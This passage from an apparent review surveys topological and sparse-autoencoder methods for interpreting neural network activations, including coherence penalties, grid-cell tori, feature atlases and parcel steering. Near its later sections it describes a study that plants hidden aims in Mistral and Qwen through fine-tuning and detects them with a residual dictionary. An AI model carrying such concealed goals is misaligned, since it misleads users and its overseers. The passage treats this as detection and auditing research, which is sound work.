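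Checking every set of points for a common witness takes a lot of computation. In *Flagifying the Dowker Complex*, Huber and Schnider (2025) study a shortcut they call the Dowker–Rips complex. An edge still needs a witness, but a larger piece is added as soon as all its edges are present, as in the Vietoris–Rips construction. In classifying tissue around tumours, this made the topological computation more than 14 times faster, with essentially the same accuracy (86.1 per cent, compared with 85.7 for the full Dowker complex).

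Huber and Schnider prove that the two sides still have the same components and loops, including their barcodes as the table fills with ones. The guarantee stops there. Their counterexample is equivalent to a table with four inputs and six neurons, one neuron for each pair of inputs:

- Every two inputs share a neuron, so all six edges between the inputs are present. The shortcut fills them in to make a solid tetrahedron, which has no holes.
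- Each neuron shares an input with four of the other five. The shortcut turns these edges into a hollow octahedron, which encloses a void and has b₂ = 1.

The shortcut also changes the number of loops. For this table, both sides have three loops in the full Dowker complexes and none in the Dowker–Rips complexes.

For points in a common metric space, Huber and Schnider also show that a higher-dimensional hole on one side must have a counterpart on the other if it disappears at more than nine times the distance at which it appears. This only loosely limits how much the two sides can differ, and few holes in real data would last that long.

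### Rotating the activation space

As in the rotating-object example, turning the axes of activation space leaves the distances between inputs unchanged. The distances between neurons can change considerably. Take two uncorrelated neurons, x with variance 4 and y with variance 1, and turn the axes by 45°:

u = (x + y)/√2 and v = (y − x)/√2

Both new neurons have variance (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5, and their covariance is (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5. Their correlation is −1.5/2.5 = −0.6, so their distance in the functional graph drops from 1 to 0.4. If the original variances had been equal, the correlation would have stayed at zero.

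Dowker complexes also depend on the axes. Suppose two inputs have activations (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a neuron fires when its value is at least 0.5. Each input activates a different neuron, so both complexes have two pieces. After the 45° turn, the activations are (0.71, −0.71) and (0.71, 0.71). The first neuron now fires on both inputs, and the second input makes both neurons fire, so both complexes have one piece. The theorem holds before and after the turn, but the turn changes the complexes' shape even though it preserves the distance between the inputs.

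Whether the rotated axes describe the network equally well depends on what the network does at that layer. A rotation R turns each activation vector h into Rh. If the next step only multiplies the activations by a weight matrix W, replacing W with WRᵀ gives exactly the same result. If no other step treats the neurons individually, their axes are no more meaningful than the rotated ones, and a neuron cloud that depends on them reflects an arbitrary choice. Transformers come close to this case in the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads from and adds to.

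Most layers, however, apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so rotating the activations before that function changes what the network computes. Suppose two neurons receive the values 1 and −1. Applying ReLU and then rotating clockwise by 45° gives (0.71, −0.71), whereas rotating first and then applying ReLU gives (0, 0). The next layer can't recover the lost information, whatever its weights. One can still rotate the activations after ReLU and undo the rotation in the next layer, but each rotated column is then a mixture of neurons rather than the output of a single one.

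This is a good reason to study the neurons as they are, but it doesn't make them meaningful. The neurons in the previous section that mixed dogs with lettering could also come from a layer with a nonlinearity.

### Head-direction cells and grid cells

Head-direction cells in the brain provide the best-known case in which neurons and moments in time can share a shape. Each cell fires when an animal faces within a certain range of directions. The range differs from cell to cell, and the ranges overlap around the full circle. Each moment of a recording is like an input, so the table has one row per moment and one column per cell.

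These ranges of directions are arcs. If every overlap between arcs can shrink to a point and the recording samples the circle well enough, the neuron complex has a loop, and by Dowker's theorem so does the complex on moments. Vaupel and Dunn show this with only three neurons and six moments. Researchers who don't know what the neurons represent can use this method to infer the shape of the unknown variable from the table alone.

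Chaudhuri, Gerçek and colleagues (2019), in *The intrinsic attractor manifold and population dynamics of a canonical cognitive circuit*, took a related approach to the head-direction system during waking and sleep. They treated the activity of all the recorded cells at one moment as a point. They assumed that these points trace out a manifold with the same topology as the represented variable, and used the manifold's structure to find and decode that variable without behavioural data.

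Grid cells are a harder case. Each one fires at many regularly spaced places on the floor. Cells in one group, called a module, share the same pattern, shifted by different amounts. Their activity shows only where the animal is within the repeating pattern, so moving far enough in either of two directions returns the module to the same state. A space that repeats in two directions is a torus, the surface of a doughnut, with one piece, two independent loops and one hollow.

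A grid cell fires in many separate patches of the floor, which violates the conditions of the nerve lemma, but in only one patch of the torus. The topology therefore describes the code the cells use rather than the room, which has a different shape. *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells* found the torus in recordings of many hundreds of cells, during both waking and sleep. *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* found it even in mice running on a wheel with their heads held still.

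These findings depend on the recording as well as the neural code. *Evaluating State Space Discovery by Persistent Cohomology in the Spatial Representation System* used simulations to show that detecting the torus depends on how many cells the data include. *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology* (di Sarra, Jha and Roudi, 2025) used real data and a simple model to show that rhythmic brain activity plays a key part in making the torus appear. Local responses make a shared shape possible, but they may not be the only reason it appears in a barcode.

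### Coherent matrices

*Learning Coherent Representations* (Gaukstad, Vaupel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar condition that would force inputs and neurons to have the same shape under ordinary distances. It applies to activation matrices with no negative entries and no all-zero rows or columns.

They start by giving every input a position among the neurons. For input i, neuron j gets the weight

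wᵢⱼ = Mᵢⱼ² / (Mᵢ₁² + Mᵢ₂² + … + Mᵢₙ²)

where Mᵢⱼ is the neuron's activation on that input. The weighted average of the neurons' activation profiles, φ(i), is the input's position in the neuron cloud. In the same way, the weighted average of the inputs that activate neuron j, ψ(j), is the neuron's position in the input cloud. Squaring the activations puts more weight on the strongest responses.

A matrix is ε-coherent if it meets two conditions, each of which limits an average squared distance to ε:

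- **Local:** the neurons that respond to an input are close to their average φ(i), and the inputs that activate a neuron are close to their average ψ(j). For example, a neuron that fires on views of an object at 0° and 180° but not in between would violate this condition.
- **Covering:** each input is close to the positions ψ(j) of the neurons that respond to it, and each neuron is close to the positions φ(i) of the inputs that activate it. Every input therefore has neurons that describe it well, and every neuron has inputs that need it.

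Rows and columns have different numbers of entries, so Gaukstad and colleagues divide the distances in each cloud by that cloud's mean distance between points. For a perfect score of ε = 0, the inputs and neurons must split into separate blocks, with the same activation throughout each block.

Their main theorem uses interleavings to compare the Vietoris–Rips complexes of the two clouds. At scale t, an edge joins any two points up to 2t apart. The two families of complexes are δ-interleaved if one can map the input complex at scale t into the neuron complex at scale t + δ, and map back in the same way, so that a round trip has the same effect on holes as raising the scale by 2δ. A hole that survives this rise must also survive the round trip, so the other cloud must have a matching hole. The start and end of matching bars each differ by at most δ, and holes that last 2δ or less may have no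 match.

By the theorem, an ε-coherent matrix gives an interleaving with δ = √ε if φ and ψ are 1-Lipschitz, meaning that they never move two points further apart. The proof follows a round trip from an input to the neurons and back. The average φ(i) is rarely the profile of an actual neuron, but the local condition ensures that one lies within √ε of it. The covering condition ensures that the round trip ends within √ε of the starting point. Because φ and ψ are 1-Lipschitz, they do not increase these errors.

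Gaukstad and colleagues illustrate this with two matrices built from points on a circle. The matrix with ε = 0.18 has a matching loop in both clouds, but the one with ε = 1.46 does not.

The theorem alone doesn't explain the match at ε = 0.18. It guarantees a loop a partner only if the loop, measured in distance between points, lasts longer than 4√ε, which is about 1.7 times the mean distance. The loop in a flat, densely sampled circle lasts about 1.36 times the mean distance, so ε would have to be below about 0.12 to guarantee it a partner. The evidence for the match therefore comes from the barcodes, while the theorem explains why lowering ε should help.

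### Training a network to be coherent

Gaukstad and colleagues turned the two conditions into a training penalty called COH. It measures how far the local and covering scores exceed a target of 0.1 and averages the excess over the 15 worst rows and the 15 worst columns. They add a small multiple of this penalty to the network's usual loss during training.

They first tested it on autoencoders that pass each image through a layer of 256 neurons and then rebuild the image. The images were handwritten 6s from MNIST, rotated to 72 evenly spaced angles. The comparison included an L1 penalty, a standard way to make neurons fire on fewer inputs by penalising their total activation. A neuron counted as tuned if its responses scored above 0.5 on a scale from 0 (spread evenly around the circle) to 1 (all at one angle). The table gives averages over five training runs.

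| Training | Tuned neurons | Local score | Covering score | Neurons active per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction only | 44% | 1.11 | 0.87 | 53% |
| With L1 | 63% | 3.67 | 2.84 | 20% |
| With COH | 100% | 0.15 | 0.15 | 33% |

The L1 network had the fewest active neurons but the worst coherence scores. Sparsity limits how many images a neuron responds to, while coherence requires those images to be close together. In the run that Gaukstad and colleagues show in detail, only the COH network had the expected circle in both clouds, and the angles they recovered from the loops closely matched the true ones. The COH network's reconstruction error was about the same as the others'.

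The Lipschitz assumption nearly held. The map from neurons to inputs almost never increased a distance, and the map from inputs to neurons increased the distance for about 4 per cent of the pairs tested, by 4.5 per cent on average.

A second test used rotated 3s and 7s, which should give two circles. Across ten runs the coherence scores stayed near 0.16, but the networks reached two kinds of solution. Some kept the digits on separate circles, and others merged them into one, which preserved the angle but lost the difference between a 3 and a 7. Both solutions are coherent because the penalty rewards agreement between the inputs and the neurons, even if their shared shape doesn't match that of the images. Adding an L1 penalty to COH reliably separated the digits, but the reconstruction error rose from 0.009 to 0.014.

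The third test used a small version of BERT with a vocabulary of 2,000 words. Each row of the table was the vector that the model stores for one word, and the 256 columns were the features. The softplus function kept the entries positive. Gaukstad and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.7, a language model, whether the ten words with the highest values for each feature belonged to a single category. An average of 88 of the 256 features passed with COH, including ones for years, family relationships and units of measurement, while none passed with softplus alone. BERT's accuracy at filling in missing words was 52.4 per cent with COH and 53.3 per cent without it.

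The zero overstates the contrast, because the test was strict. One softplus feature contained almost only places, but also the words "moving" and "located". Gaukstad and colleagues advise caution about the exact counts. A second measure, which didn't rely on a language model's judgement, compared each feature's top 20 words with groups of neighbouring words in an ordinary version of the model. With COH, about 77 features shared more than half their words with such a group, compared with one for softplus alone. This is good evidence that the features became easier to interpret, but weaker evidence about topology, because nobody knows what shape a vocabulary should have.

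The penalty produces the coherence in these experiments. Without it, the overall scores ranged from about 0.5 in the small BERT to 1.1 in the autoencoder trained on rotated 6s. So a loop among the inputs of an ordinary network is no reason to expect one among its neurons, or the reverse. If an existing layer's activations are never negative, a researcher could compute its local and covering scores before comparing its two clouds. Gaukstad and colleagues have tried the penalty only on small networks and one layer at a time. They expect it to have little effect on ordinary classifiers, because training tends to pull each class into a tight cluster, leaving few shapes within a class to preserve.

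## What does the shape of a set of learned features show?

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) mainly to avoid neurons with mixed meanings, like the four whose loop combined dogs and lettering. Li and colleagues note that learned features tend to respond in more consistent contexts than neurons do, so a cluster of features is more likely to be meaningful.

Whoever trains an SAE chooses its number of features, whereas a network's number of neurons is fixed by its design. One layer of Gemma-2-2b produces 2,304 numbers per token, and the SAEs in the studies below turn these into about 16,000 or 65,000 features. The features also come from a second round of training, and repeating that training can produce a different dictionary.

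The rotating object from the first section shows how much dictionary width matters. The table compares three dictionaries whose decoder directions are spaced evenly around the circle. Each can rebuild all eight inputs exactly.

| Features in the dictionary | Active features per input | Loop among decoder directions | Loop among activation profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 or 2 | None | None |
| 4 | 1 or 2 | r = 1.414 to 2 | r = 1.732 to 2 |
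| 8 | 1 | r = 0.765 to 1.848 | None |

The inputs form the same ring in every row. Three features are too few to make a loop. With eight features, each input activates only its own feature, so no two features are ever active together. All the activation profiles are then equally far apart and merge into one solid piece with no loop, even though the decoder directions form a clear ring.

Features with nearby decoder directions may be variants of one concept or redundant near-duplicates. Bricken and colleagues observed "feature splitting", in which several narrow features in a wider dictionary replace one broad feature. Split features can point in similar directions while rarely being active together, like the eight features in the table.

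### Graphs of features from GPT-2 small

*Topological Data Analysis and Mechanistic Interpretability* applies a variant of Mapper to the features of an SAE that OpenAI trained on GPT-2 small. The published graph represents each feature by its activity across a body of text and compares features by cosine similarity. Each node's label lists the words that most often activate its features.

One part of the graph has three groups in a row:

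- "regard to", "attributed to", "associated with", "likening to"
- "connect", "link", "belong", "contribute", "refer"
- "in conjunction with", "listening to", "according to", "access to"

The essay interprets this as a progression from conceptual relationships to more explicit and detailed ones. This interpretation is based on inspection by eye, and the pattern could also be grammatical. Nearly all the words in the three groups precede or contain "to" or "with", so the features may be close because they help predict a preposition. It is also hard to see why "according to" is more explicit than "attributed to". One could test the proposed order by giving people the three lists without the graph and asking them to put the lists in order.

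The essay's examples come from the densest region of the feature cloud, and it leaves open whether the sparser regions have any interesting structure. Its graphs were made with Cobalt, a program from BluelightAI. Gunnar Carlsson, who helped make the graphs, also writes on the company's behalf, so the essay's verdict that the method is "quite powerful" isn't independent. The company has since offered topological tools for exploring features of two small Qwen3 language models. Its *Cross Layer Transcoders for the Qwen3 LLM Family* reports clearer and more abstract features than in other analyses, but describes this evidence as anecdotal.

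The later version of the graph, a notebook that uses decoder directions, led to a more interesting discovery: a large group of "previous token" features, which respond to the token just before the current one. A language model had written a short explanation of each feature, and most of the explanations for this group were wrong. The graph didn't use the explanations, so it grouped these features together despite the errors.

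The group may also relate to a known mechanism. Language models contain induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated patterns. If "Ada Lovelace" appears early in a text and "Ada" appears again later, an induction head helps to predict "Lovelace". This requires information about which token came before "Lovelace" the first time. If one attention head writes this information, or if the model reserves part of its activation space for it, the decoder directions would be close together. The notebook suggests both explanations but reports no test of either.

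### Parallelograms and word length

Li and colleagues looked for structure at three scales in the features of Gemma-2-2b. At the smallest scale, they looked for groups of four features that form an analogy. If one direction in activation space represents "capital of", then the step from "Austria" to "Vienna" should be parallel to the step from "Switzerland" to "Bern". The four points form a parallelogram if the steps are also equal in length, and a trapezoid if they are not.

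They calculated the difference between every pair of decoder directions and grouped similar differences with k-means clustering. The groups were mostly noise. To understand why, they examined the model's activations for pairs of words with known relations, which didn't form neat parallelograms either.

One cause was word length. "Vienna" is one letter shorter than "Austria", while "Bern" is seven letters shorter than "Switzerland". If the activations represent length as well as meaning, the differences between the activations for each capital and its country point in different directions, even when the change in meaning is the same. In the earliest layer, these differences varied mainly along a direction that closely followed word length.

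Li and colleagues removed such distractions with linear discriminant analysis, which finds the directions that best separate known groups. The parallelograms and trapezoids became much clearer. However, the method is given the word pairs that share a relation and chooses directions that bring them together. The improvement is therefore good evidence of structure only if it also holds for word pairs left out of the fit. The result also concerns the model's activations, so it doesn't establish that the SAE's features form parallelograms.

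### Lobes and chance

The results are stronger at the middle scale. Its lobes are groups of features that tend to be active in the same 256-token block of text. Li and colleagues checked whether the features in each lobe also have similar decoder directions. To form the lobes, they ran 50,000 documents through the model and counted, for every pair of features, the blocks in which both, only one, or neither was active.

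The measure that worked best was the phi coefficient, which is the correlation between two columns of zeros and ones. Suppose two features are each active in 20 of 100 blocks, and both are active in 15 of them. Then 5 blocks have only the first feature, 5 have only the second, and 75 have neither:

φ = (15 × 75 − 5 × 5) / √(20 × 80 × 20 × 80) = 0.69

Dividing the features into two lobes separated those for code and mathematics from those for English text. Dividing them into three split the English lobe into one part for short messages and dialogue and another for scientific papers. These groupings do not use decoder directions.

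Li and colleagues then tested the link between lobes and directions in two ways. They clustered the features again by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions and measured how well the new clusters matched the lobes. The agreement was 954 standard deviations above the level for randomly shuffled labels. They also trained a simple classifier to predict a feature's lobe from its decoder direction. Its accuracy on features left out of training was 74 standard deviations above the level for random directions.

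These tests show that co-use and direction are related, but not that the relationship is strong, because with 16,000 features even a weak one can be many standard deviations from chance. The lobes are also very broad. Li and colleagues found the code and mathematics lobe with all five measures of co-use they tried, which is reassuring, but a reader could tell code and mathematics from other documents without looking inside the model.

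At the largest scale, the variances of the cloud of decoder directions along its main axes, which are the eigenvalues of its covariance matrix, fell roughly as a power of their rank. In layer 12, the exponent was −0.47, so the hundredth axis had about 100^−0.47, or 11 per cent, of the variance of the first. In layer 0, the exponent was −0.24, so the hundredth axis had about 33 per cent. A cloud with no preferred direction would have roughly equal variances along all its axes.

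The decline was steeper for the SAE's features than for the model's activations, so some of it may come from how the SAE divides the activation space. Li and colleagues leave the cause open. They also describe the cloud as most strongly clustered in the middle layers, where they report lower "clustering entropy". This is inconsistent with their definition, in which clustering entropy rises as clustering gets stronger.

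### Ball Mapper and chosen concepts

A graph of every feature quickly becomes too crowded to read, so *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) starts from a list of concepts. One of its lists has 1,448 everyday things in 53 categories, such as food and mammals. For each concept, the paper's tool finds features whose written explanations have a similar meaning. It draws on about 65,000 features from each of Gemma-2-2b's 26 layers.

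The tool arranges the selected features with Ball Mapper, a simpler form of Mapper that uses no filter or separate clustering program. The user chooses a radius, and the program picks enough features as centres that balls of that radius cover all the selected features. Each ball becomes a node, and a link joins any two nodes that overlap, as in ordinary Mapper.

The tool shows this graph beside a UMAP layout for comparison. In one case, three features about music albums shared a node. Two of them were nearest neighbours among the original vectors, but UMAP distorted how close they were. Another node contained features for sugar, honey and bees, which linked the food and animal categories. Features for food and electronic devices were mixed in layer 0 but mostly separate by layer 25.

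In the middle layers, UMAP showed two large clusters where Ball Mapper showed many small ones. Yan and colleagues take the small clusters as a sign that features become more specialised there. But by default the tool shrinks the radius until no node has more than five features, and smaller balls share fewer features. The number of separate clusters therefore depends partly on this limit. The small clusters would support the claim about specialisation only if they persisted over a range of radii.

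The selection step may also leave features with poor explanations out of the graph. The "previous token" group from GPT-2 small would be easy to miss with this tool, since most of that group's explanations were wrong. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend heavily on the quality of the explanations.

### NeuroCogMap's 270 parcels

*NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents an atlas of features, meaning a catalogue divided into regions, which it calls parcels after the areas in brain maps. Each parcel is a group of features that have similar activation profiles and can come from different layers.

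The data were question-and-answer pairs from many test collections. Each answer was split into sentences, and each feature's activation was averaged over the tokens in each sentence. The result is an activation matrix with one row per sentence and one column per feature. For Gemma-2-2b, the matrix has about 426,000 columns, covering the features from all 26 layers.

Most of the construction consists of deciding which columns to keep and how to group them:

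1. **Removing rare features.** A feature had to be active in more than 3 per cent of the sentences. Its activation also had to vary by more than a tiny amount.
2. **Removing broad features.** For each activation profile x, Sun and colleagues calculated G = 1 − mean(|x|)² / mean(x²). A feature that is equally active on every sentence has G = 0. One that is equally active on 10 per cent of sentences and silent on the rest has G = 0.9. For Gemma-2-2b, they set the cut-off at the median.
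3. **Clustering the rest.** They reduced the profiles to fewer dimensions and assigned each feature to the parcel with the lowest cost.

The cost of putting a feature in a parcel is

cost = 1 − cosine similarity to the parcel's average + 0.01 × average distance in layers

If a feature comes from layer 10 and all the features in a parcel come from layer 20, the second part of the formula adds 0.1, which has the same effect as lowering the cosine similarity from 0.9 to 0.8. Parcels tend to stay within nearby layers partly because of this penalty.

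The screening favours common features, so the atlas leaves out features that respond to a single rare subject. This is a serious gap for anyone looking for unusual behaviour, because the model could have a feature for a rare but dangerous request that no parcel contains.

Sun and colleagues chose the number of parcels by scoring every multiple of ten from 10 to 300. Cluster tightness made up 40 per cent of the score, and the rest came from a language model's judgement of whether the parcels had good descriptions and whether those descriptions overlapped. The best score was at 270, near the top of the range. The same procedure gave 270 parcels for Gemma-2-9b-it and 240 for Llama-3.1-8B. These numbers are similar, but they partly depend on how finely a language model can describe the clusters.

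### How coherent are the parcels?

To check that each parcel has a consistent subject, Sun and colleagues took the ten texts that activated each parcel most strongly. They turned each text into a vector with a separate language model and compared the vectors by cosine similarity. The average similarity was 0.638 for texts from the same parcel and 0.433 for texts from different parcels. These figures measure how similar the texts are in meaning, not how similar the features' decoder directions or activation profiles are.

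The difference is clear, but it can arise even if a parcel's features don't form a coherent group. If one very active feature dominates a parcel's total, the parcel's top ten texts will all be ones that strongly activate that feature, so they will resemble one another even if the parcel's other features respond to something else. Comparing the top texts of individual features within a parcel would be a stricter test.

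Sun and colleagues also tested whether descriptions of the parcels could predict their activity. A language model read each parcel's top examples and wrote a name and description, such as "Contradiction Analysis". For texts from 40 other data sets, a language model then used the descriptions to predict which parcels would be most active. The predictions beat those based on random clusters, neurons or keywords alone. The correlations were still low, at 0.21 for Gemma-2-9b-it and 0.27 for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.15 and 0.17 for the best alternatives. The descriptions therefore contain information about the parcels but miss most of what determines their activity.

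Repeating the clustering with 16 settings gave similar parcels. The average overlap between matching parcels was 0.786, where 1 means they contain exactly the same features. The settings varied only the number of clustering steps and the amount of detail kept when reducing the dimensions. Training a new SAE or using different texts could change the parcels more, but these runs didn't test either.

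The three models have separate dictionaries, so Sun and colleagues matched parcels across models by description. They found the closest descriptions, asked a language model to judge the best candidates, and compared the matched parcels' activity on the same sentences. The activity of matched parcels was much more strongly correlated than that of random pairs. This shows that different models have groups of features that respond to similar texts. But the method gives every parcel a best match, however poor the fit, so the models could still divide their features at different boundaries.

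### Steering with parcels

An atlas is more useful if changing a parcel changes the model's behaviour as its description suggests. Sun and colleagues tested this by adding a parcel's decoder directions to the model's activations:

h′ = h + γ(m₁d₁ + m₂d₂ + … + mₖdₖ)

Here h is the activation vector, dᵢ is the decoder direction of a feature in the parcel, and mᵢ is that feature's highest observed activation. They do this at each layer for that layer's features. A positive γ strengthens the parcel and a negative γ suppresses it.

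Sun and colleagues had linked the parcels to 45 abilities, such as verification and ethical reasoning. Correct answers to questions related to an ability were less likely when a parcel linked to it was suppressed than when an unrelated parcel was. In the other two models, some of these differences weren't statistically significant. The test is also partly circular, because they had already used the effects of such interventions to help choose the links.

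They also used the parcels to correct specific faults. For each fault, they compared good and bad responses to find the parcels whose activity differed most, then strengthened up to three and suppressed up to three others. They chose the strength of these changes on one set of examples and measured the result on another. The table gives some of the results.

| Test | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
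| Refusing harmful requests (AdvBench) | Gemma-2-2b | 38.3% | 98.6% |
| Refusing harmful requests (AdvBench) | Llama-3.1-8B | 72.4% | 79.8% |
| Avoiding stereotypes about disability (BBQ) | Gemma-2-2b | 56.2% | 88.8% |
| Avoiding stereotypes about disability (BBQ) | Llama-3.1-8B | 50.1% | 54.3% |
| Avoiding stereotypes about disability (BBQ) | Gemma-2-9b-it | 88.4% | 84.8% |
| Answering misleading questions correctly (TruthfulQA) | Llama-3.1-8B | 26.9% | 29.9% |

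The gains are large in the smallest model and modest in the others, and steering made Gemma-2-9b-it's responses about disability slightly worse. The refusal scores count only responses to harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would score 100 per cent. Showing that the 98.6 per cent reflects better judgement requires measuring refusals of harmless requests too.

The method is also crude. With γ = −1, it subtracts the highest observed activation of every feature in the parcel, even where the feature was inactive. With γ = 0.5, it adds half of each feature's maximum at once, a combination that may never occur in ordinary text. Steering can therefore show that a parcel's directions affect the output, but it is weaker evidence about what the parcel does when the model runs normally.

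The meaning of a parcel's activity can also depend on the question. The parcel named "Country Identification" was more active in false answers on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, but more active in true answers on NQ-Open, a set of direct factual questions. High activity in this parcel therefore doesn't by itself indicate a false answer. A plausible explanation for the difference is that recalling facts about countries helps with direct questions but can reinforce popular myths.

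### Order and influence

A feature cloud can't show the path of a single input through the model. Shuffling the rows of an activation matrix doesn't change the distance between any two columns, so the cloud of activation profiles contains no information about the order of the rows. Decoder directions are the same for every input, so they can't show the path either. Colouring each node of a feature graph by its average activation on one input shows which families of features the input activates, but not how one family affects another.

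Sun and colleagues try to add this missing information by estimating connections between parcels. Each SAE feature has an encoder direction and becomes more active as the layer's activations move in that direction. Sun and colleagues compare the decoder direction of a feature in an earlier layer with the encoder direction of a feature in a later one. If the cosine similarity is positive, activity in the earlier feature tends to make the later one more active. The strength of the connection between two parcels is the average over all such pairs of features.

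These strengths come from the weights of the SAEs, so they are the same for every input. They also leave out what the layers in between do to the signal. For individual answers, Sun and colleagues measure how the activity of two parcels is correlated across tokens, and they acknowledge that these correlations don't establish the direction of influence. To show that one parcel drives another on a given input, one would have to suppress the first and see whether the second changes.

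### One dictionary for several models

NeuroCogMap compares models by matching descriptions after the fact. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, Wu and Che (2026) instead train a single dictionary on several models at once. Their atlas is a catalogue of features that serves as shared coordinates.

When four language models process the same text, one trained encoder converts all four sets of activations into a single list of 65,536 feature values, z. Each model has its own decoder, which rebuilds that model's activations from z. Feature 500, for example, therefore has the same activation profile for every model, but its decoder direction differs between models.

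Wu and Che add a fifth model by keeping the encoder fixed and training only a new decoder. The four original models still have to process every text, because z comes from their activations. A strong decoder direction for feature 500 therefore means that the new model's activations change when feature 500 is active in the original four, not that anyone has detected the feature separately in the new model.

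The quality of the fit shows how much the new model has in common with the others. Wu and Che measure the fraction of variance that the atlas fails to explain:

unexplained fraction = ‖h − ĥ‖² / ‖h − h̄‖²

where h is the model's activation vector, ĥ is the reconstruction and h̄ is the average vector. With Mistral as the new model, the fraction was 0.59. With Qwen-2.5 as the new model, it was 0.73, compared with 0.31 to 0.41 for the four models in that atlas. Qwen is also difficult to reconstruct when it is one of the original four, with a fraction of 0.53. Its score as a newcomer therefore reflects this difficulty as well as any features that the other models lack.

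An ordinary feature cloud leaves out anything its dictionary did not learn. Wu and Che partly address this by training a second SAE on h − ĥ, the part of the new model's activations that the atlas did not reconstruct. Features in this residual dictionary may reflect behaviour that the original models do not share.

They tested the idea by using LoRA to plant hidden aims in Mistral and Qwen. The three aims included promoting a fictional dessert brand and advocating the ancient theory that planets move in epicycles. The residual dictionary ranked the planted aim first in all six test runs, and interventions based on it reduced the planted behaviour to zero in both models for all three aims. On Mistral, neither an SAE trained on that model alone nor a dictionary shared between two models ranked the aim first.

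Because Wu and Che knew the right answer in advance, this is strong evidence that the method can find a narrow aim added by a little extra training. But an aim that developed during ordinary training might be spread across many features, some of which might already be in the atlas. If the original models had the same hidden aim, the atlas could learn it as a shared feature, leaving little of it in the residual.

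Wu and Che also found a group of residual features in Qwen that nobody had planted. They were active on texts about emergency powers, media suspensions during unrest, and putting law and order before individual rights. Strengthening or weakening the group changed how often the model refused political questions and how it framed its answers, while its answers to 100 unrelated prompts showed no change. Wu and Che say this result describes Qwen relative to the four other models and the prompts they used. With a different set of original models, some of these features might belong to the shared atlas.

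## Can a set of learned features reveal a curved structure in the activations?

A single learned feature has one direction, so it can represent an amount but not a position on a circle. Several features together can represent both. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) used a sparse autoencoder to find the best-known example, a circle of weekdays in GPT-2 small. Each point in the circle is a token, though later accounts often call it a circle of features.

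### What the points in the weekday circle are

Engels and colleagues made the plot in three steps:

1. They clustered the features by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, which gave 1,000 clusters.
2. They ran the autoencoder on the model's activations for many tokens, set every feature outside one cluster to zero, and rebuilt each activation from the features that remained. They ignored tokens that activated nothing in the cluster.
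3. They plotted the rebuilt activations along their main directions of variation.

The feature cloud is used only in the first step, to choose which columns to keep. The plotted points are rows of the activation matrix, rebuilt from those columns. In one cluster, the tokens for the days of the week formed a circle in calendar order. The tokens for the months and for the years of the twentieth century did the same in two other clusters.

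The circle appears in the second and third directions of variation. The first direction measures how strongly the token activates the cluster. The circle widens as this strength increases, so Engels and colleagues describe the full shape as closer to a cone.

To find such clusters without looking at every plot, Engels and colleagues scored every cluster by how poorly it could be described as two separate things sharing a plane. These could be independent quantities, such as latitude and longitude, or alternatives that never occur together, such as breeds of dog. The weekday, month and year clusters ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000, so the score is useful for drawing up a shortlist but doesn't identify the circles by itself. The researchers found few other clusters they could interpret, and they don't know whether such structures are rare or the method misses them.

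### Activations as sums of points on curves

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* offers a theory of how a group of features can represent a curve. It assumes that an activation is a sum of points, each from a different manifold:

x = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₛ

For a sentence about a cold Tuesday, p₁ might be a point on a temperature curve and p₂ a point on a weekday circle. Only a few of the many manifolds contribute to any one activation. If every manifold is a straight ray from the origin, this becomes the usual assumption behind sparse autoencoders that each concept has one direction.

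The researchers use this as a model to reason with and do not claim that real networks satisfy it. They call the word "manifold" partly a convention and partly a hope, and use it to mean a curved, low-dimensional structure on which activations appear to lie. Whether real activations meet the strict mathematical definition is an open question.

A curve usually needs more directions than it has degrees of freedom. One angle gives the position on a circle, but the circle lies in a plane, which takes two directions to describe. If a manifold needs k directions, an autoencoder captures it at precision ε when there is one fixed set S of at most k features such that

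‖x − Σ fᵢ(x)dᵢ‖ ≤ ε for every point x on the manifold

where fᵢ(x) and dᵢ are the activities and decoder directions of the features in S. In other words, the same few features must rebuild the entire manifold.

A theorem in the paper gives conditions under which capture is possible:

- The dictionary contains k features whose directions span exactly the space that the manifold occupies.
- No two features in the dictionary are too similar. The size of their cosine similarity must stay below 1/(2k − 1), which is 1/3 for a circle, so their directions must be at least about 70° apart.
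- The autoencoder rebuilds every point on the manifold with an error of at most λ.

An idealised decoder then captures the manifold with an error proportional to λ. This decoder chooses features one at a time, always taking the one that best matches what is still missing from the reconstruction. A trained autoencoder computes all its feature activities in one pass and may choose differently, so it may not achieve the error that the theorem shows is possible with a given dictionary.

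The conditions are also hard to meet. Near-duplicate features anywhere in the dictionary violate the second one. The idealised decoder can also use negative amounts of a feature, which an ordinary autoencoder can't. In the rotating-object example, the features East and North can rebuild the full circle if negative amounts are allowed, but only the quarter from 0° to 90° otherwise. Changing the constant offset b to (−1, −1) would fix this, but then every input unrelated to the object would have to activate both features to cancel the offset.

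### Capture, shattering and dilution

An autoencoder can also represent a manifold by tiling it, using different features for different regions. The paper distinguishes two forms of tiling, shattering and dilution.

| | Features in the group | Features active on one input | Couplings within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | About k | All of them | Mostly positive |
| Shattering | Many more than k | One or very few, each with its own stretch | Mostly negative |
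| Dilution | Many more than k | Several, in overlapping sets that change along the manifold | Mixed |

The eight-feature dictionary in the previous section is a simple case of shattering, because each view of the object activates its own feature. All three arrangements can rebuild the activations accurately, so a low reconstruction error doesn't show which one an autoencoder has learned.

The couplings in the last column come from the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. Each feature i has a state sᵢ, which is +1 if the feature is active and −1 if it isn't. The model gives each combination of states a probability proportional to

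exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

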